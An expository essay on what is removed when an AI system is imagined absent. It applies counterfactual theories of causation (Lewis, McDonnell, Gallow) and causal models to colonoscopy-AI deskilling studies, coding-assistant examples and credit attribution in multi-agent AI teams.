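# What is removed when an AI system is supposed absent

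## What does it mean to suppose an AI system away?

Claims about the effects of an AI system compare the actual world with a supposed one in which the system is absent. Examples are "Without the AI, the doctors would have missed more tumours" and "The model saved us a month of work". Such claims are counterfactuals, meaning claims about what would have been true if something had been different. The supposed world without the system is the baseline. Speakers rarely specify exactly what is missing from the baseline, although this can determine whether the system is judged useful or harmful.

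Near the end of 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the software turned on or off automatically, depending on the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, counted how often the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. In the three months or so before the software arrived, the doctors did so in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 25.3% of 734 examinations with the software on and in 22.4% of 648 with it off.

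Suppose two managers at one of these centres, Anna and Piotr, accept all three figures and, for the sake of argument, that nothing but the software explains them. Anna says the software raises detection by about three points, because if the centre switched it off tomorrow, the rate would drop from 25.3% to 22.4%. Piotr says it has lowered detection by about three points, because if the centre had never bought it, the rate would still be 28.4%. No further fact about the software will settle this, because Anna removes only the running program and leaves the doctors as months of use have made them, while Piotr also removes the program's effects on the doctors.

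The same ambiguity may affect the clinical trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which detection was 44.7% with such software and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of this gain arose because doctors in the control groups had already become worse at searching unaided. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the control doctors in those trials had used the software before.

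The evidence is weaker than Anna and Piotr suppose. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment, the study was observational, and a suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022 helped to nearly double the number of examinations in the later period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), measured both absences by following 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after they gave it up. The share of examinations in which less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without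 it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the periods before and after use did not differ significantly, and experienced doctors showed no significant change at any point. The choice between the two absences would therefore have made little difference in Norway. It matters where a system has lasting effects on its surroundings, and whether it does has to be measured.

### How a causal model represents an absence

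A causal model is a set of variables and equations for how each variable depends on its immediate causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, the framework now dominates philosophical discussion of causation. The encyclopedia's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times whether there is meat on the grill. Suppose the gas knob is on high, the flame is high and the meat is well done. To find out what would have happened if the flame had been low, one replaces the equation for the flame with the value "low" and leaves every other equation alone. The meat comes out rare, and the gas knob stays on high.

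This operation is an intervention: it sets a variable by hand and cuts it off from its usual causes. In a drawing with arrows from causes to effects, it breaks the arrows that point into the variable. Its consequences run forward only, so nobody reasons back from the low flame to a knob that someone must have turned down. (The philosopher David Lewis pictured the change as a minor miracle.)

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) illustrates the procedure with two diagrams of a dice game. In the factual diagram, a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. The altered diagram is a copy in which the red die has a six on every side. Each diagram has its own version of every variable, so one can compare the two scores, and Holtman gives the probability that the altered score is higher as 5/6. That figure assumes that the green die lands the same way in both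 worlds, so the altered score is higher unless the factual red die shows a six. If the player threw the green die again in the altered world, the probability would be 20/27, or about 74%, so the result depends on what the supposed world keeps from the actual one.

A model of the Polish centres needs four variables:

- whether the centre ever introduced the software;
- how well its doctors search unaided;
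- whether the software is on during a given examination;
- whether the doctor finds an adenoma.

Introducing the software affects both the doctors' skill and whether the software can be on, and those two together affect detection. Anna sets "on during this examination" to "off". This affects only detection, so skill keeps its actual, lowered value. Piotr sets "ever introduced" to "no", which affects detection partly by changing skill. Both interventions are well defined, and the model contains no reason to prefer either.

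Intervening on a variable differs from learning its value, which statisticians call conditioning. Take an invented clinic with two variables, the difficulty of the patient and the state of the software. Half the patients are hard to examine. The doctors decide when to use the software, and they switch it on for nine in ten hard patients and one in ten easy ones. Someone who learns that the software was off during an examination has evidence about the patient: only one in ten of the "off" patients is hard. Someone who pulls the plug learns nothing of the kind, and the patient on the table is as likely to be hard as before, one chance in two. In symbols,

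P(hard | off) = 0.1, but P(hard | do(off)) = 0.5,

where "do" marks the intervention. Anyone who estimates the world without the software from the occasions when doctors left it off will therefore compare easy patients with hard ones. Randomised trials exist to break that arrow, and the date-driven switch in Poland had the same purpose, although Zhou notes that the study leaves unclear whether every unaided patient in the later period came from the randomisation.

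### Four candidates for removal

An AI system is spread over several kinds of thing, and a person who imagines it gone may have any of four in mind.

A trained model's weights are the stored numbers that determine how it responds to inputs, and a running copy is one process executing those weights. Running copies can be stopped while the weights remain, as in a dispute that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In spring 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered a temporary stop to ChatGPT in Italy, partly over the personal data used in its training. The order halted the service but did not extend to the weights of GPT-3.5, the underlying model, which may already have absorbed some of the contested data. When the service returned, OpenAI, which developed both, did not make clear publicly whether it had removed or isolated any personal data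 used in the earlier training.

Past outputs are text, code, decisions and other products that persist outside the system. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, had turned billions of photographs from the web into faceprints, stored strings of numbers that customers could match a new picture against. A legal settlement in the United States restricted access to these past outputs but not to the recognition algorithm, so Clearview could keep selling the algorithm without the database. Italy had instead stopped the running service and left the weights intact.

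The last candidate is the system's influence on the people who build and use it. The Polish doctors may be one example, and programmers are another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, had earlier found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%, and in August 2025 it began a larger experiment with newer tools (METR 2026). More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably makes its estimate of the speed-up too low, as one would expect if the developers who gain most from the tools are the ones who decline. An experimenter can switch off a developer's tools, but the developer's attachment to them remains and affects who agrees to take part.

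### What goes, when it goes and what replaces it

"Without the AI" runs together three choices, and picking a candidate makes only one of them.

What is removed also depends on when the system is removed. If a company deletes a coding assistant's weights today, last year's code stays in its products and the programmers keep their habits. If the weights had vanished before the first release, the code and the habits would be gone too. An early removal takes away everything that followed from the system unless the speaker deliberately puts some of it back. A causal model permits this because it allows interventions on several variables at once. One can suppose, for example, that Clearview's algorithm never existed but that the faceprints somehow did. But people who say "if they had never built it" seldom notice how much the implied date removes along with the system.

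The effect attributed to an AI system also depends on what takes its place when it is removed, which could be nothing, noise, a person or another system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window while Billy stands by, ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't. If Suzy's throw is removed and Billy is allowed to act, the window still breaks, so her throw seems to have made no difference. If Billy is instead held to what he actually did, which was nothing, the window stays intact. The same problem arises when a hospital would otherwise have bought a rival's software. The effect of *this* product on its patients may be close to zero while the effect of having any such product is large, so a vendor and a regulator can each quote the figure that suits them. A near-copy of the same system is a particularly problematic replacement,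 and Lewis's notion of excision is meant to rule it out.

### Current definitions do not settle the matter

An agreed definition of "AI system" might help settle what has to be removed. In March 2026, Sun and colleagues published a review of the definitions in use. They searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym, and kept 37 of the 896 papers they found. They also searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. Across both searches, they counted 83 definitions of "system" and related terms and 43 of "model", with some definitions counted twice. Many of the definitions of "model" described it only as part of a system.

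Most official definitions of an AI system belong to one family, which runs from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig through the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, to international standards and the EU's AI Act. In 2019 the OECD used "model" to mean a representation of the system's environment. By 2024 it was also using the word for the component that turns inputs into outputs, and the review lists five different descriptions of a model in that year's document alone. The effect of removing the model therefore depends on which meaning is used. An agent without a representation of its environment may still have a rule for choosing actions, but it cannot choose any without the component that turns inputs into outputs.

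Sun and colleagues propose a clearer distinction between model and system for today's neural networks. A model is the trained parameters plus the architecture, meaning the full specification needed to run them. A system is one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Small trained add-ons that adjust a model's weights are therefore part of the model, but the temperature setting (which controls how random the output is) and the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) are not.

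This boundary is sensible, but the paper does not draw it consistently. According to the text, a stored system prompt can be a core component of the system, but according to a table in the same paper, it is not a component. The database that a chatbot searches for reference material counts as part of the system in one passage and appears among the open questions in another. The paper also leaves open whether an agent's tools belong to the system.

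If everyone adopted the proposal, "remove the model" would mean roughly "remove the weights", which is progress. But neither "model" nor "system" would cover running copies, because both terms exclude the intermediate computations that distinguish a working system from an idle one. Both also exclude past outputs and influence on people. The proposal does include training data within the scope of the model, though hardly anyone who imagines a world without a chatbot means to delete the books and web pages it learned from. The definitions serve a different purpose, which is to ensure that an identifiable party carries each legal duty.

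A Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers blamed the model, but the court pointed to their system prompts and design choices. Without the model, the app would produce no text at all, while without the prompts, on the court's reading, it would no longer routinely produce explicit text. The proposed definitions label the model and the prompts correctly but don't specify which to remove when asking what caused the harm.

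Formal definitions of agency and impact must specify what is removed when an AI system is supposed absent, because many of them score a system by the difference between the actual world and a baseline without it. Several of the safety designs that Holtman lists put a counterfactual term of this sort directly into the reward that an agent maximises. If a definition leaves this unspecified, either the score cannot be computed or the programmer's unstated choice determines what the agent will try to do.

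## What does it take for something not to have occurred?

Philosophers encountered this gap with something much simpler than an AI system, a single event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. In *The Non-occurrence of Events*, McDonnell applies this theory to Socrates, who drank hemlock and died. If he hadn't drunk it, he wouldn't have died, so the drinking caused his death. To check this, we consider the possible worlds where the drinking doesn't occur and pick the one most like the actual world. This excludes worlds where Socrates throws himself off a cliff instead.

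This reading allows a world that nobody had in mind, in which Socrates drinks slightly less hemlock. A different drinking replaces the actual one there, so the actual one has not occurred, but Socrates still dies. The reading therefore implies that the hemlock did not kill him. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, recognised that the nearest alternative to an event is almost the same and has almost the same effects. He answered that people who suppose an event away imagine excision, which means cutting the whole event out of history so that no part of it remains, nor anything close to it.

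Lewis also offered a way around the question, which is to alter the cause in many ways, rather than remove it, and check whether the effect changes too. For diagnostic software, one could vary the advice and see whether doctors' decisions change. But the test need not include a case in which the software is absent, so it doesn't by itself establish a claim that begins "without the AI".

An obvious difficulty with excision is that something has to fill the gap it leaves. L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, whom McDonnell quotes, ask what the removal would leave behind, "The Void?" Suppose Suzy throws a ball at a bottle. If one cuts out the whole region in which she throws, including her arm, the ball and the air, the surrounding air rushes into the hole and may do more damage than the ball.

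Paul and Hall turn to a distinction between default and deviant states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes defaults as states that people consider "normal" or "natural", and Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, calls whatever departs from them deviant. An obvious way to use the distinction is to replace the event with the default, so that Suzy stands still with the ball in her hand. This works well for throws but less well for technology, where what is normal changes. When the Polish endoscopy centres introduced their software in 2021, an examination without it was normal. Once software is part of the routine, its failure is deviant, and restoring the default would mean leaving the software on.

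### Two standards and a bottle

McDonnell sets aside the default-and-deviant approach and tries to make excision precise. "The event did not occur" can mean that nothing of the event remains (the excision standard) or that the event differs, however slightly (the change standard). A causal claim involves two events, and either standard can apply to each, so there are four possible definitions of causation. McDonnell tests them on a case in which Suzy throws a heavy red ball at a wine bottle and breaks it, assuming that the ball's colour makes no difference to the breaking.

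| Cause | Effect | What causation requires | Does Suzy's throw count as a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excision | Excision | Removing the throw alters every aspect of the breaking | No: the glass keeps its colour |
| Change | Change | Any alteration of the throw alters the breaking somehow | No: a green ball does the same |
| Change | Excision | Any alteration of the throw alters every aspect of the breaking | No: a green ball does the same |
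| Excision | Change | Removing the throw alters the breaking somehow | Yes: the bottle stays whole |

Only the last row agrees with common sense. McDonnell concludes that a simple counterfactual theory needs a double standard, under which we remove the cause completely and then ask whether the effect differs at all.

Under this definition, far too many things count as causes. All matter exerts some gravity, so removing even a distant star would slightly alter how the bottle breaks. Too many things also count as effects, because removing something completely leaves a void that disturbs everything nearby. McDonnell fixes both problems by counting only essential features, which are those that characterise an event in a given context. The bottle's smashing is essential, for example, but the colour of its glass is not. An effect fails to occur if it lacks at least one essential feature, but a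 cause is gone only if it lacks all of them. If the throwing is what matters about the cause, then the cause is gone when Suzy stays where she is and doesn't throw.

Let O(x) mean that all of x's essential features are present, and P(x) that at least one is. Lewis's original conditional for a cause c and an effect e was

¬O(c) □→ ¬O(e),

and McDonnell's is

¬P(c) □→ ¬O(e),

where ¬ means "not" and □→ means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". In the nearest worlds where the cause does not even partly occur, the effect does not wholly occur.

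The repair weakens the argument that led to it. If smashing is the effect's only essential feature, a breaking that lacks one essential feature lacks them all, and excision on both sides now gives the right answer about Suzy. The double standard needs an effect with at least two essential features. McDonnell gives an example when discussing whether causation passes along chains. Someone throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites the curtains. Without the salts there would still have been a flame, but not a purple one, so the salts count as a cause of the purple flame only if a partial change in the effect is enough. The example also shows why a cause of a cause may not be a cause of the final result, since nobody would blame the salts for igniting the curtains. Similarly, if a chatbot makes a hospital's appointment letter friendlier and the patient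 turns up because of the date in it, the chatbot caused the friendly letter but not the visit.

The result depends on which features are essential, and McDonnell leaves that to context. One passage lists Suzy, a ball and a throw as the essential features, so excision requires that all three be absent. Suppose the event is instead colonoscopy software marking a polyp, and its essential features are the software, the mark and the polyp. Removing the event then removes the polyp too, so the doctor finds nothing, and the software gets credit for a discovery the doctor might have made unaided. Avoiding this requires deciding beforehand that the polyp stays, but excision was supposed to settle what stays.

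McDonnell argues that two later families of theory relocate the problem without solving it, though both seem to escape it. Contrastive theories name the alternative to the cause in the causal claim, and the full version also names an alternative to the effect. Drinking hemlock rather than wine caused Socrates's death, while drinking hemlock rather than jumping from a tower did not. These statements don't conflict, but someone still has to decide which alternative is relevant. Interventionist theories, which work with causal models, include the alternatives as possible values of a variable. If the possible values for Socrates's drink are hemlock, wine and nothing, the hemlock caused his death. If they are only hemlock and arsenic, it did not, because he dies either way.

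That is a fair criticism of theories of causation. But the relocation is useful to someone who has to state what an AI system did, because it makes the alternative explicit, so "the software rather than no software" is no longer confused with "the software rather than a competitor's".

### The date of the miracle

Excision specifies what must be missing from the supposed world, but not how it came to be missing. That history matters a lot for a system that took years to build.

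In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) assumed for the sake of argument that the laws of nature are deterministic. Under such laws, nothing could have gone differently now unless the whole past had been different or something had broken the laws. Lewis chose a small break, which he called a miracle. In the ordinary case, the supposed world matches the actual one exactly until shortly before the time in question. Then something minor changes, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in someone's brain, and events follow the actual laws from there. The short lead time avoids absurd jumps, such as a match instantly crossing the foot between it and the striking surface so that someone can strike it now.

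His main example was President Nixon and a button that starts a nuclear war. Nixon never presses it, and Lewis wanted it to be true that if he had, war would have followed. He therefore compared several worlds in which Nixon presses the button:

- A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button, and the war happens.
- No miracle occurs, so the entire past is different.
- A second small miracle stops the signal in the wire. The world goes on looking much like the actual one, except that Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and his memoirs may come out differently.
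- An enormous miracle stops the signal and also wipes away the fingerprints, the memories and every other trace.

Lewis ranked the considerations that determine similarity so that the world with the war would be the nearest. The most important is to avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law. The second is to maximize the region that exactly matches the actual world, and the third is to avoid even small, local violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing.

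Now take an invented colonoscopy at ten o'clock one morning, and suppose that the software was absent from it. The miracle could happen at various times:

- **At 9:59**, the switch fails. The installed system, the developers' plans and the doctors' habits stay as they were, and one examination goes ahead without help.
- **A year earlier**, the hospital's buyer declines to sign the contract. The product exists elsewhere, but these doctors have never used it.
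- **Five years earlier**, the developer who had the idea thinks of something else. The project never starts, so there are no plans, no product and no habits.

The software is absent at ten o'clock in all of these worlds. Each needs only one small miracle, so the world where the switch fails ranks closest on Lewis's account, because it preserves the longest stretch of actual history. His standard reading therefore gives Anna's world, in which the doctors have already worked with the software. Piotr's world requires supposing that an earlier event, such as the purchase, did not happen.

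Even then, the miracle comes as late as it can. If the developer's managers had not approved the project on 1 March, then in the nearest such world they hesitate at the last moment, with the plans already written, and approve it on 2 March. The 2 March approval is again Lewis's almost identical event. Supposing that they never approved the project rules out this later approval but keeps the written plans, so anyone who wants to remove the plans too must say so explicitly.

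Some suppositions imply that history changed before the date they mention. Pruss (2003) notes in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* that if Al Gore had been president in November 2001, he would presumably have been president since Inauguration Day in January. Pruss also explains why an earlier miracle can be smaller. If Nixon is nowhere near the button, putting him there instantly takes a large miracle, but a small one beforehand could lead him to walk there.

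Adam Elga argued in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) that in many ordinary cases Lewis's account fails to deliver the asymmetry he wanted, in which the future depends on the past but not the reverse. Hall and Paul (2013), in *Metaphysically Reductive Causation*, agree and add that the ranking seems designed to give the results Lewis wanted. They also object to the gap between the miracle and the event, because it makes the immediate past depend on the present. Still, they think the small-miracle recipe is close to what a theory of causation needs. Their own version changes the state of the world at the exact time of the event, as locally as possible, and then runs the laws forward.

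Hall and Paul's recipe gives nearly the same result as a late miracle for a switch, but a strange result for a chatbot with millions of users. If the chatbot vanishes at noon and everything else stays in place, people lose their work mid-sentence and flood the help desk. Those are effects of a sudden disappearance, and few people who wonder what the world would be like without the chatbot mean to include them. This is another form of the void that worried Paul and Hall. An early miracle avoids the shock, but it requires guessing what the developers, users and rival companies would have done in the intervening years.

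### Removal without a miracle

Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, objects to the miracle itself. The objection uses a gambler who is certain that the laws are deterministic and never broken, and who must choose between two bets. Bet A pays $10 if no miracle ever happens and nothing otherwise. Bet B pays $1 if no miracle ever happens and $11 if one does. She should obviously take A. But if she does, then on Lewis's account, a miracle would have happened had she taken B instead, and B would have paid $11. Causal decision theory, which recommends the act that would bring about the best outcome, therefore favours B. If we keep the laws and suppose a different past instead, the theory gives equally bad advice about a parallel bet on the initial conditions of the universe.

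Gallow solves this by holding fixed everything that the supposed change does not causally influence. The gambler's choice influences neither the laws nor the initial conditions, so if she had taken B, there would have been no miracle and the initial conditions would have been the same. Under determinism, these two facts guarantee that she takes A, which seems to contradict the supposition that she took B. Gallow accepts each statement separately but rejects the rule for combining them. The variables in a correct causal model must be able to vary independently, and her choice, the laws and the initial conditions cannot all do so. No correct model therefore contains all three, and the theory does not determine what would have happened to the laws and the initial conditions taken together.

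This changes little about what is removed. Within a model, Gallow's procedure is the familiar intervention on a variable. If the variable is whether the switch is on at ten o'clock, the result is Anna's world. If it is whether the project ever starts, the product and the habits disappear too. Choosing the variable thus plays the role that choosing the date of the miracle plays in Lewis's account. The two accounts differ about the moments just before the change, when Lewis may need a technician's hand to slip but Gallow can leave the technician's actions as they were. Someone who dislikes miracles can therefore use Gallow's account and reach the same conclusion about the software.

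Gallow also gives an example of removing something from the distant past. If Jesus had never existed, there would have been no Catholic Church, and so no Defenestration of Prague, an episode in Bohemia's religious disputes some sixteen centuries later. But the birth of Jesus did not guarantee the defenestration, since slight differences in his early life could have changed later history. Likewise, even if today's chatbots would not exist without some early language model, that model may not have been enough to produce them.

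### From an event to a model

These theories suit events because an event has a time and a place, whereas a trained model may last for years on many machines. "If the model had not existed" contains no date. Lewis admitted that the method of keeping the past exactly as it was until a miracle occurs could not, as it stood, handle such suppositions. His examples included "If Collett had ever designed a Pacific", about a British railway engineer and a type of steam locomotive. His general theory of similarity between worlds does cover undated suppositions, but it leaves context to determine how much each kind of similarity counts. It is more practical to treat the model as a set of events, such as the end of its training, the release of its weights or a single run on a given afternoon, and to state which of them is missing.

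Copying affects how far back the removal reaches. Suppose the weights of a model had not existed at noon today. If one company keeps them on its own servers, a small miracle this morning might suffice, such as an engineer typing the wrong command. If thousands of people have downloaded them, emptying every disk this morning would take thousands of separate miracles, and Lewis ranks avoiding widespread violations of law above preserving the past. The nearest world without the weights is then probably one in which the company never released them, and which therefore lacks everything people have since made with their copies. So the same supposition may remove far more for an open model than for a closed one. Lewis's ranking does not quite settle this, because his big miracles are varied as well as widespread, and thousands of identical deletions are not very varied.

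Excision also doesn't reliably exclude near-copies. Suppose a model's only essential feature is its exact weights. Then lacking one essential feature is the same as lacking all of them, so the excision standard is equivalent to the change standard. The nearest world without the model contains one that differs in the last decimal place of a single weight and gives practically the same answers. Excluding the near-copy requires describing the model more broadly, for instance by what it can do, but a broad enough description will also exclude systems that other people built.

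Gallow's theory has trouble with the relation between an AI model and its running copies. A copy cannot run at noon unless the weights exist somewhere at noon, so the variables for the weights and the run cannot vary independently and do not belong in the same causal model. Gallow's example is poker. Someone who had not played cards would not have played poker, but playing cards did not cause the poker, because playing poker was a way of playing cards. The theory therefore cannot be used to evaluate "if the weights had not existed at noon, no copy would have been running at noon", which is plainly true. This problem does not arise when the variables concern different days. The weights could be missing on Monday and a copy could still run on Friday if someone trained the model again in between, so Monday's weights and Friday's run can be cause and effect.

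## How much does the verdict depend on what is removed?

Once someone has said which parts of a system are missing, and since when, the system's effect is a matter of arithmetic, at least in a case simple enough to have a formula. Take an invented software firm that uses a coding assistant. The number of serious bugs in its product each year is

bugs = 200 − 60L + 30C − 10H.

L is 1 if the assistant reviews new code and 0 if it doesn't. C is 1 if the product still contains code the assistant wrote in earlier years and 0 if it doesn't. H is the number of human reviewers. The firm employed ten before it bought the assistant and cut the number to four because of the assistant.

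| Supposed world | Calculation | Serious bugs | Apparent effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual world | 200 − 60 + 30 − 40 | 130 | |
| Stored weights deleted, loaded copies still running | 200 − 60 + 30 − 40 | 130 | None |
| Running copies stopped as well | 200 + 30 − 40 | 190 | Prevents 60 |
| Past code gone as well | 200 − 40 | 160 | Prevents 30 |
| All ten reviewers restored as well | 200 − 100 | 100 | Adds 30 |
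| A rival assistant in its place | 200 − 50 + 30 − 40 | 140 | Prevents 10 |

As with Anna and Piotr, the sign of the effect depends on what is removed. Here, the assistant affects the number of bugs in three ways. Its reviews prevent 60 bugs, its old code adds 30, and the staff cuts add 60, because six reviewers left and each would have caught ten. Stopping the running copies removes only the reviews, the one helpful effect, so this comparison makes the assistant look best. Each further removal also takes away a harm, which makes the assistant look worse.

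If the firm had used the rival instead, the rival's reviews would have caught 50 bugs rather than 60, code it had written earlier would also have added 30, and the firm would still have four reviewers. Choosing this assistant over the rival therefore prevents ten bugs, regardless of how having any assistant has affected the firm.

The table leaves out some combinations that a manager might care about more. If the firm cancels the assistant and rehires the six reviewers but keeps the old code, it has 200 + 30 − 100 = 130 bugs, the same as now. If it keeps the assistant and rehires the reviewers, it has 70. These figures help with next year's budget, because the manager can change the subscription and the staff more easily than years of old code. The figure of 100 bears on whether buying the assistant was a mistake, considering only bugs and not the six salaries.

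### One cause, several routes

Philosophers have long puzzled over causes with opposing effects. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) retells Hesslow's example of a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis (blood clots). The pill may also lower the risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancy, which makes it more likely. *Path-Specific Effects* (2019) defines the effect along a single route as, roughly, how much the outcome would change if a change in the cause affected it only by that route. For the assistant, these effects are −60 through its reviews, +30 through its old code and +60 through the staff cuts, for a total of +30.

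There is a good argument for reporting only the direct effect. The pill's chemical effect on the blood is the same whether or not a woman is likely to become pregnant, so that figure carries over from one population to another, while the total effect does not. Similarly, another firm considering the assistant may want to know that the assistant's reviews catch 60 bugs, since that firm can keep its own reviewers. But if nearly every buyer cuts its reviewers, the total effect is a better forecast of what will happen to the next buyer. Which figure is more useful therefore depends partly on how reliably buyers cut their reviewers, which someone would have to find out.

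The invented formula is also unusually simple, because it only adds and subtracts, so each route contributes the same amount whatever happens on the others. Suppose instead that 20 of the 60 bugs caught by the assistant's reviews arise where new code meets the assistant's old code. Removing the old code then prevents 30 bugs if the copies have stopped (190 falls to 160) but only 10 if they are still running (130 falls to 120). So how many bugs are blamed on the old code depends on what else is already missing.

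One solution is to average over the possible orders of removal. With the number of reviewers held at four, the old code adds an average of 20 bugs and the reviews prevent an average of 50, which gives the correct net of 30 prevented. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide a coalition's gains among its members. It divides the total fairly by one standard, but it doesn't determine whether the staff cuts belong in the total.

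### Four ways to remove an agent from a team

Nobody can rerun a firm's year without its assistant, but researchers can rerun a team of AI agents. Each agent is a language model with its own role, instructions and tools. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, altered the members of such teams in four ways and compared the credit that each member received. Their formula for agent i is

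φᵢ = Σ w(S) [ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)].

S is a set of other agents that the experimenters have already altered, and ν(S) is the team's average score with those agents altered. The bracket is the change in the score when agent i is altered too. The sum runs over all such sets, each weighted by w(S). A negative result means that the team does worse when the agent is altered, so the original agent was helping. The simplest version, leave-one-out, alters only one agent. The Shapley version averages over all the sets.

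"Altered" could mean any of these:

- **Ablation:** the agent is gone, and the rest of the team runs without it.
- **Imagined removal:** the team doesn't run again. A language model acting as a judge reads the transcripts of the original run and predicts whether the task would have succeeded without the agent's contribution.
- **Model replacement:** the agent keeps its role, instructions and tools, but another language model does the work.
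- **Prompt optimisation:** the agent keeps its model but receives improved instructions.

The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for every agent and its open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the replacement. The four sets of tasks were crafting puzzles based on Minecraft (PlanCraft), office chores involving calendars, email and customer records (WorkBench), research questions about a fixed library of documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and competitive programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Teams had four or five workers and came in four structures. Workers in independent teams didn't communicate, while those in decentralised teams shared their findings with one another. Centralised teams added an orchestrator, an agent that handed out subtasks and wrote the final answer. Hybrid teams also had an orchestrator, but their workers could communicate directly.

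Imagined removal is the closest of the four to what people usually do when they wonder how things would have gone without an AI system. Judging every possible reduced team on PlanCraft cost about $7 per team structure, compared with $264 for running them. But the judges' predictions disagreed with the real outcome in 30 to 52% of PlanCraft cases, mostly because the judges predicted success where the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better a judge than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and asking a judge to criticise and revise its first answer didn't consistently help. The judges were often better at ranking the reduced teams than at predicting how well each would do.

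One likely reason for the optimism is that the judges read transcripts from runs in which the agent was present, so the other agents' messages may already contain what it found. The results for programming teams fit this explanation. The judges' estimates were close to the truth when team members worked independently, but when members communicated, the judges greatly overestimated teams that lacked the Coder, the only agent able to write a solution. Leaked information can't explain everything, though, since the judges also greatly overestimated independent teams on the research questions.

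### The orchestrator and the Coder

Ablation and replacement give the most different results for the orchestrator. Removing it lowered the success rate by 16 to 34 percentage points in every centralised and hybrid team, measured by the Shapley value. Replacing its model generally had an effect between a four-point loss and a three-point gain, so having an orchestrator mattered much more than which model filled the role.

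Part of the orchestrator's importance may also come from the scoring. Lu and colleagues warn that the common practice of giving a team zero when it can't run fails to separate an agent's contribution to the task from its role in keeping the team running. Yet their additional experiments include configurations that score zero by definition because no worker or orchestrator remains. In an actual office, the workers might start talking to each other or appoint one of themselves to coordinate, so a rule that forbids this assumes that nothing replaces the orchestrator.

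To measure how unequally the credit was spread, Lu and colleagues used normalised entropy, a number that is 0 if one agent accounts for all the effect and 1 if every agent accounts for the same amount. If pᵢ is agent i's share of the total effect, ignoring signs, and n is the number of agents, then

H = −(1 / log n) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

In centralised PlanCraft teams, entropy was 0.580 under ablation and 0.929 under replacement. So the teams appear to depend heavily on a few members under ablation, but almost equally on all members under replacement.

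That contrast reversed in decentralised PlanCraft teams, which have no orchestrator (0.713 under ablation and 0.469 under replacement), and in the centralised teams with leave-one-out instead of the Shapley value (0.534 under ablation and 0.387 under replacement). High entropy also doesn't necessarily mean equal importance. Entropy uses only shares, so a team in which every replacement makes a tiny, random difference can look like a team of equally important members. The median effect of a replacement was 0.012, or about one task in a hundred. The orchestrator's separate figures are better evidence that the two interventions measure different things.

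The Coder in the programming teams is a different case. Removing it cut the success rate by 62 points in independent teams and 64 in decentralised ones, which is unsurprising because no other agent had the tool for writing a solution. Ablation removed that tool along with the agent. Replacement left the tool in place and still lowered success in every team structure, so the Coder's model mattered too. Better instructions raised success by only two or three points, so an agent can be indispensable and still have little room for improvement.

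WorkBench has the opposite problem, because two of its agents had identical jobs handling customer records and email. Either agent adds nothing while the other is there, so leave-one-out gives neither much credit, even though the team may need one of them. The Shapley value avoids this problem because it also includes smaller teams in which the other agent is already missing. The number of systems removed matters even more when several copies of one system are at work.

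### Choosing the substitute, and the score

When an AI system is replaced, the verdict depends on the substitute, as the row for the rival assistant suggests. Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on PlanCraft. With three agents replaced, Llama-3.1-8B kept the team close to its original performance, while three versions of Qwen3 left it five or six points lower, even though the largest had four times as many parameters as the Llama model. The smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, took practically no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent. Removal and replacement are therefore not always separate categories.

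The choice of what to remove can even reverse the practical advice. MDTeamGPT is a team of AI agents that imitates a medical consultation, with a triage doctor, specialists, a lead physician and reviewers. Lu and colleagues scored it on diagnosis and medical ethics, replacing GPT-5-mini with Qwen 3.5 in one role at a time. Replacing the specialists' model improved the ethics score most, by six points, but modestly reduced diagnostic accuracy. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered the ethics score by eight points and accuracy by one. When they replaced the models behind the specialists, the triage doctor and the reviewer that archives the team's reasoning together, the ethics score rose by four points and accuracy held steady. Deleting three agents, rather than replacing their models, lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

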